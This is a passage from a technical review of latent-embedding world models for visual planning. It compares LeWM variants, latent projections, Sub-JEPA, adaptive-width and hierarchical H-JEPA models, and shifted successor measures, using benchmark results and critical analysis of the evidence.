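Several recent methods try to correct distances without state labels. LeWM's encoder divides each image into patches and computes features for each patch. Fang and colleagues add a loss that makes the relative distances between final embeddings match those between the averaged patch features. With goals 50 steps away, this loss raised LeWM's success rate from 45.1% to 50.3% on Push-T, from 58.0% to 71.8% on TwoRoom and from 48.1% to 50.5% on OGBench-Cube. But replacing SIGReg with another Gaussian regularizer helped just as much on TwoRoom, so matching the patch-feature distances may not be essential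 there. The method also assumes that these distances are already useful.

*LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the predictor so that a matrix that depends on the action updates some coordinates and a transformer updates the others. On TwoRoom, the latent distances of LeWM and DINO-WM level off as the walking distance to the goal grows, so they give a planner far from the goal little indication of whether it is getting closer. LiND-JEPA's distances keep rising over a longer range. With goals 100 steps away, LiND-JEPA succeeded in 94% of attempts on TwoRoom, compared with 22% for LeWM, but in only 11% on Push-T, compared with 16% for LeWM. The new predictor may account for some of the gain on TwoRoom.

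Another approach changes how the planner measures distance without changing the encoder. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) argues that LeWM's embeddings keep the necessary state information but lie near a curved surface. A straight line between two embeddings can leave that surface and make distant states look close. The paper proposes measuring distance along a graph that links neighbouring embeddings instead.

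*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) freezes the encoder and predictor and trains a small adapter on the embeddings. Training starts near the goal, where ordinary latent distance often works, and uses the order of frames in the resulting trajectories to teach the adapter to give later frames a generally lower cost. In 50 attempts per task, success rose from 54% to 98% on DotWall and from 82% to 96% on PointMaze. An adapter cannot recover information the encoder has discarded, so the embeddings for these tasks already contained most of the information needed for planning.

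## When fewer dimensions are enough

How many dimensions an embedding needs depends on how the agent uses it. Two coordinates, x and y, completely describe where a dot is in a maze, and the distance between two such pairs is zero only if the positions coincide. But the same two coordinates are too few for an agent that has to express each goal as a weighted sum of them. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, study agents that learn about an environment before they receive any reward and then need no further training when one arrives. One such method uses successor features:

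1. Choose an encoder φ that gives each state d features.
2. From recorded data, learn ψ, the discounted sum of the features that the agent can expect to meet in the future. Do this for a whole family of policies, each of which has a weight vector z and takes the action with the largest ψᵀz.
3. When a reward r arrives, use linear regression to find the weights z for which φ(s)ᵀz comes closest to r(s).
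4. Run the policy that belongs to those weights.

The policy is optimal if a weighted sum of the features reproduces the reward exactly. Two coordinates can't do this for an ordinary goal. Suppose the dot is equally likely to be anywhere in an open square, with x and y between −1 and 1, and the reward is 1 in a small region around (0.2, 0.1) and 0 elsewhere. If the region covers a share p of the square, the regression gives

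φ(s)ᵀz ≈ 3p(0.2x + 0.1y).

This fitted reward is highest in the corner (1, 1), so the agent goes there. It would go to the same corner for any goal with positive x and y. If the goal is in the exact centre, the fitted reward is zero everywhere.

The encoder has lost nothing, since its rank equals the number of state variables. What the method lacks is a feature such as x² + y². Apart from a constant, the negative squared distance to the goal is

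−(x² + y²) + 0.4x + 0.2y,

so adding this one feature lets the agent express the distance to any point. Adding ten irrelevant features, such as the brightness of ten lamps, would raise the rank from 2 to 12 and leave the agent in the corner.

Touati and colleagues also study forward-backward representations, which learn the features and the predictions together. With d features, these too give exactly optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. When the recorded data were good, they still reached 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on the reward.

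### Sufficient and collapsed embeddings

Whether a low-rank embedding is enough for an agent that uses latent distance depends on which goals the agent must tell apart. The embedding is sufficient for a set of goals if every goal's confusable set contains only states that satisfy that goal. If a confusable set contains a state that does not satisfy the goal, the embedding has lost information the agent needs or gives it too little weight, whatever its rank.

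Whether an embedding is sufficient depends on both the goals and the encoder, and can't be decided by counting state variables alone. An angle that ranges over a full turn is a single variable, but any continuous encoder that maps it to one coordinate gives two different angles the same value. Encoding the angle as its sine and cosine avoids this but requires a second dimension.

### Distance along predictable directions

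If an embedding has more dimensions than its goals require, the extra dimensions can dominate latent distance, as Hu and colleagues' formula showed. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, remove some of them from a trained LeWM without retraining it.

Their method uses the fact that SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards variance 1 in every direction at every time step. Suppose the next embedding is a linear function of the current one plus independent noise, z′ = Az + η. The covariance of z′ is then AAᵀ plus the covariance of the noise. Since the total must be the identity matrix I, the noise covariance is

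Σ = I − AAᵀ.

Fitting A therefore also reveals how predictable each direction is. A direction that A multiplies by 0.9 has a noise variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If A multiplies it by 0.3, the noise variance is 0.91, so the current value says almost nothing about the next. The full procedure is:

1. Encode the recorded trajectories with the frozen encoder.
2. Fit A to transitions of one to four model steps, ignoring the actions.
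3. Find the k eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
4. Plan as before, but score each candidate by ‖Uᵀ(ẑ − g)‖, where ẑ is its predicted final embedding and g is the goal's.

Jang and Ryoo require AAᵀ = AᵀA, which makes the same directions the most predictable at every horizon. Without this constraint, the most predictable directions one step ahead could differ from those ten steps ahead.

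With goals 50 steps away, the method raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% on TwoRoom and from 42.0% to 96.7% on a U-shaped PointMaze. On a larger PointMaze, success rose by 15.3 percentage points. The tests used one world model and 50 start–goal pairs per task, so the first two gains are far too large to be chance, but the third is less certain. On Reacher and OGBench-Cube, the method did no better than a random subspace, and Push-T needed all 192 directions.

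Random subspaces of the same size gave no comparable gain on the navigation tasks, so the choice of directions matters there. But on most tasks, a fairly small random subspace worked about as well as the full embedding. Jang and Ryoo take this as a sign that much of the embedding is irrelevant to planning. The evidence is weak, because a random projection mixes all 192 coordinates and shrinks most distances by a similar factor, so candidates can keep roughly the same ranking even if every coordinate matters.

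Keeping the directions with the most variance also worked less well, by an average of 13.1 points with the distant goals. SIGReg makes the variances nearly equal, so they give little indication of which directions to keep.

### What the projection discards

The most predictable directions don't necessarily contain every goal variable. Jang and Ryoo trained linear probes on the retained directions for OGBench-Cube. The figures show the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect:

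| Quantity | 2 most predictable directions | 32 most predictable | 128 most predictable | 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, first horizontal coordinate | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Cube, second horizontal coordinate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Cube height | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Gripper opening | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

Two directions are almost enough to recover the cube's horizontal position. But even with 32, a linear probe recovers no information about whether the cube is on the table or in the air. A planner that used those 32 directions could treat a cube resting at the target and a cube held above it as nearly the same outcome. The random subspace captures horizontal position much less accurately but keeps some information about height.

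One possible reason is that A does not account for the actions, so it may fail to predict the motion of a gripper that opens on command. The method also ranks an unchanging lamp among the most predictable things in the scene, but this does little harm if the lamp appears in both the start and goal images.

The loss is more gradual on Push-T. The 32 most predictable directions explain 56% of the variance in the sine of the block's angle and 59% in its cosine. With 128 directions the figures are 84% and 89%, and with all 192 they are 91% and 93%. This fits the finding that planning on Push-T needs the full embedding.

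### Does the projection depend on the regularizer?

The derivation assumes Gaussian embeddings, so Jang and Ryoo retrained LeWM on TwoRoom with other ways of preventing collapse. A higher departure score means a less Gaussian embedding:

| Training method | Target distribution | Departure from Gaussian | Success before projection (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | Gaussian | 2.83 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
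| VISReg | Gaussian | 1.52 | 40.0 | 98.7 |
| RDMReg | Sparse and non-negative | 23.80 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Stop-gradient only | None | 42.63 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

They conclude that the gain reflects how closely the embedding follows the Gaussian model. The order of the results is consistent with this, but RDMReg's embeddings are far from Gaussian and gain almost as much as SIGReg's. The clearest difference is between models with and without an explicit regularizer, and it is hard to conclude more from four models on one task.

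The constraints on A also matter. An unconstrained linear fit reached 82.0% on TwoRoom but stayed at 42.0% on the U-shaped maze, no better than LeWM without projection.

### Regularizing small projections

*Sub-JEPA* reduces the number of dimensions in use during training. LeWM applies SIGReg to the whole embedding, whereas Sub-JEPA applies it separately to K fixed random projections, each with 192/K coordinates.

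Every projection still has to vary, which rules out a constant embedding, but different projections may carry the same information. If 32 projections divide the space into perpendicular groups of six coordinates, every group can repeat the same six Gaussian variables. Each group then passes its own test, although the effective rank is only 6. SIGReg on the full embedding would penalize this repetition.

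Success rates in percent, averaged over six seeds, depend strongly on the size of the projections:

| Training | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 84.33 | 82.67 | 84.67 | 67.33 |
| 16 projections of 12 coordinates | 93.67 | 81.00 | 89.00 | 69.00 |
| 32 projections of 6 coordinates | 95.00 | 84.00 | 28.00 | 76.33 |
| 64 projections of 3 coordinates | 92.00 | 74.33 | 9.00 | 67.67 |

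With the best setting for each task, Sub-JEPA had a lower effective rank and a higher success rate than LeWM on all four tasks. Rank fell most on TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube, where success rates also rose most. *Sub-JEPA* takes this as strong evidence that a full-space Gaussian forces the rank too high. However, results on four tasks can't establish that the lower rank caused the gains, and the new regularizer also made the embeddings' paths through time straighter.

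On Push-T, six coordinates per projection were too few. Success fell from 89% with 12 coordinates to 28% with six. The paper attributes the drop to an unreliable training signal from testing so few coordinates, particularly when the agent and the object are tightly coupled. It reports no ranks or probe results for the failed runs, so they may have lost the block's angle or failed for another reason.

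The successful Push-T model still encoded the angle. A linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.884 with the true angle, slightly below the 0.902 for LeWM. With a nonlinear probe, the correlations for the two models differed by no more than 0.001.

### Learning how many coordinates to use

In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) train a network to choose the number of dimensions instead of fixing it in advance. During training, the network picks a length k for each sequence. The predictor then receives only the first k coordinates of the embedding, with the rest set to zero, and has to predict the whole next embedding. This rewards the encoder for putting the information most useful for prediction in the first coordinates.

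Ordinary SIGReg would require all coordinates to have equal variance, even those that are often zero. Achituve and colleagues replace its target with a mixture in which the first k coordinates are Gaussian and the others are zero. Under this target, the variance of coordinate j equals the probability that k is at least j. If k is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three coordinates have variances 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

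For planning, the network looks at the start and goal images, chooses one length for the episode, and the planner measures distance in those coordinates only. The comparison below is with LeWM at its best fixed width, over three training seeds and 200 test episodes:

| Task | LeWM success (%) | LeWM coordinates | Adaptive success (%) | Adaptive coordinates, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 95.0 | 32 | 100.0 | 8 |
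| Push-T | 92.7 | 160 | 96.0 | 53 |
| Reacher | 84.5 | 160 | 85.8 | 49 |
| OGBench-Cube | 72.3 | 96 | 79.0 | 16 |

Push-T again uses the most coordinates. On OGBench-Cube, 16 coordinates are enough only for the tested goals, which depend on the cube's position and not on the gripper's state.

A simulation of two oscillators gives a cleaner test, because four numbers describe its state exactly. A linear probe on a four-coordinate LeWM explained 98.0% of the variance in these numbers, compared with 93.0% for six coordinates and 90.4% for eight, so the extra coordinates made the state harder to recover linearly. A probe on the first four coordinates of an eight-coordinate adaptive model explained 98.3%.

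A compact embedding that works for one environment may not work for a model trained on several. When Achituve and colleagues trained one adaptive model on TwoRoom and a DeepMind Control task together, its success rate on TwoRoom was only 36%. They don't identify the cause.

### An ant without legs

The hierarchical world model in *H-JEPA* is more deliberately designed to discard variables. Its first level is a LeWM. Each higher level encodes the embedding from the level below and predicts twice as far ahead as that level, so one step covers 5 moments of simulated time at level 1 and 20 at level 3.

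The highest level plans first, searching for a sequence of abstract actions that ends near the goal's embedding at that level. The first state it predicts becomes a subgoal for the level below, and this repeats down to level 1, which chooses the actual movements. On AntMaze, the three-level version reached the goal in 73% of attempts, compared with 18% for LeWM, and used less computation.

On AntMaze, nonlinear probes could locate the ant at every level but recovered less about its legs at higher levels. The legs swing back and forth while the body moves slowly through the maze, so the legs' position many steps ahead is hard to predict. On Push-T, OGBench-Cube and DROID, the fastest and slowest variables change at more similar rates, and the second level lost little information. The AntMaze representations can lose information about the legs without a drop in rank, because SIGReg acts on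 every level.

Losing information about the legs is harmless in the AntMaze test, because an attempt succeeds if the ant's body comes within a set distance of the target position, and every goal image shows the same neutral pose. The 73% success rate therefore does not measure performance on goals that involve a pose.

Suppose the goal is to stand at the target with one leg raised. The top level's embedding of this goal would be almost the same as its embedding of standing there normally, so it would produce the same plan for both. Level 1 still represents the legs, but it plans towards subgoals in level 2's embedding, which retains little information about the pose.

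The planner shortens its horizon on a fixed schedule during each attempt and eventually skips the upper levels, wherever the ant is. On AntMaze, it then continues to measure distance in the embedding of the highest level it has skipped, whereas on Push-T and OGBench-Cube it switches to the goal embedding of the level still in use. Making the same switch on AntMaze would let the raised leg directly affect the cost, but a test with pose goals would be needed to show whether the ant could then reach them.

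### Abstraction and planning in stages

H-JEPA changes two things at once. It measures distance in a more abstract embedding, and it breaks a long task into short ones. To isolate the abstract embedding, *H-JEPA* let level 1 plan the whole route by itself and changed only the embedding in which it measured distance to the goal. These are success rates in percent for the three-level models:

| Task | Separate LeWM | Level 1 alone, its own distance | Level 1 alone, level-3 distance | Full hierarchy |
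|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0 | Below 22.0 | 22.0 | 73.3 |
| Four rooms with a moving distractor | 40.7 | 43.3 | 71.3 | 96.0 |
| OGBench-Cube | 32.0 | 24.7 | 14.0 | 60.0 |
| Push-T | 40.0 | 30.7 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

On AntMaze, the abstract distance alone gives at most a small improvement over LeWM, and planning in stages alone gives a larger one. HWM, a hierarchical planner whose levels all share one embedding, succeeded roughly 40% of the time, a little over half as often as H-JEPA at the same depth. Most of the remaining gain appears only when the planner combines stages with abstract embeddings.

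With four rooms, the abstract distance improves flat planning by 28 points, probably because it ignores the distractor. But HWM and H-JEPA perform similarly there, so planning in stages seems to make the abstraction largely unnecessary. On OGBench-Cube, using the level-3 distance nearly halves success, yet the full hierarchy does well. The three-level model may do poorly on Push-T because the episodes are short, which left it with only 58% of LeWM's training transitions.

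Short stages help because distance to a nearby subgoal is a more reliable guide than distance to the final goal. Along expert routes through AntMaze, level-1 distance to the final goal fell unevenly, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between elapsed time and decreasing distance. For distance to the next subgoal, the correlation was 0.94 with both H-JEPA's embeddings and HWM's shared embedding.

Level-1 distances on AntMaze are almost constant except close to the goal, while distances at higher levels rise smoothly along the corridors. The planner may benefit from these smoother distances rather than from losing information about the legs, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects. An embedding that kept the legs at a low weight might have the same advantage.

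### Skipping the first few steps

A result about long-run behaviour helps explain why few dimensions may be enough far from a goal and too few close to it. The successor measure records how often an agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. For a fixed policy with transition matrix T and discount factor γ, it is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) point out in *Shift Before You Learn* that a low-rank matrix does not approximate M well, although many methods assume it does. M's first term, I, records only where the agent is now, and it distinguishes every state from every other. If T is symmetric, no singular value of M can be below 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53 for γ = 0.9. Dubail et al. therefore skip the first k transitions and use TᵏM, the shifted successor measure.

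The earlier example, in which a gripper changes state more often than a cube changes sides, shows the effect. With γ = 0.9, the singular values are:

| What the direction distinguishes | No shift | First two transitions skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Cube on the left or right | 3.57 | 2.29 |
| Gripper open or closed | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Combinations of the two | 1.17 | 0.03 |

A rank-2 approximation keeps the first two rows. Without a shift, this omits two sizeable values. After the shift, the approximation is almost exact.

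Dubail and colleagues show that the error of a rank-r approximation is at most √(σξ), where σ is the largest singular value it omits. The term ξ is a sum of all the singular values, each weighted by how strongly its direction involves the worst-affected state. Here every state is involved equally, so ξ is the unweighted sum. The shift lowers the bound from 4.4 to 0.8 and the actual error from 1.69 to 0.06.

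The approximation gains accuracy but loses short-range detail. If the goal is to have the cube on the right and the gripper open, an agent can expect 3.99 discounted visits to the goal when it starts in that state, and 2.80 when it starts with the cube on the right but the gripper closed. After the shift, the figures are 3.09 and 3.05, and the rank-2 approximation gives 3.07 for both. The approximation still distinguishes the right side of the table from the left, but it no longer distinguishes a released cube from one in the gripper.

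In a discretized PointMaze, policies based on low-rank approximations did best with a shift greater than zero. When the rank is limited, giving up some short-range detail to represent the whole maze more accurately can therefore help. That detail matters in the last few steps, when the agent has to choose between neighbouring states.

Achituve and colleagues' adaptive model shows a similar pattern on Reacher. In two of three training runs, it tended to use 64 coordinates when the arm started close to its goal and 32 when the arm started farther away. In the third run, it used 64 for every episode.
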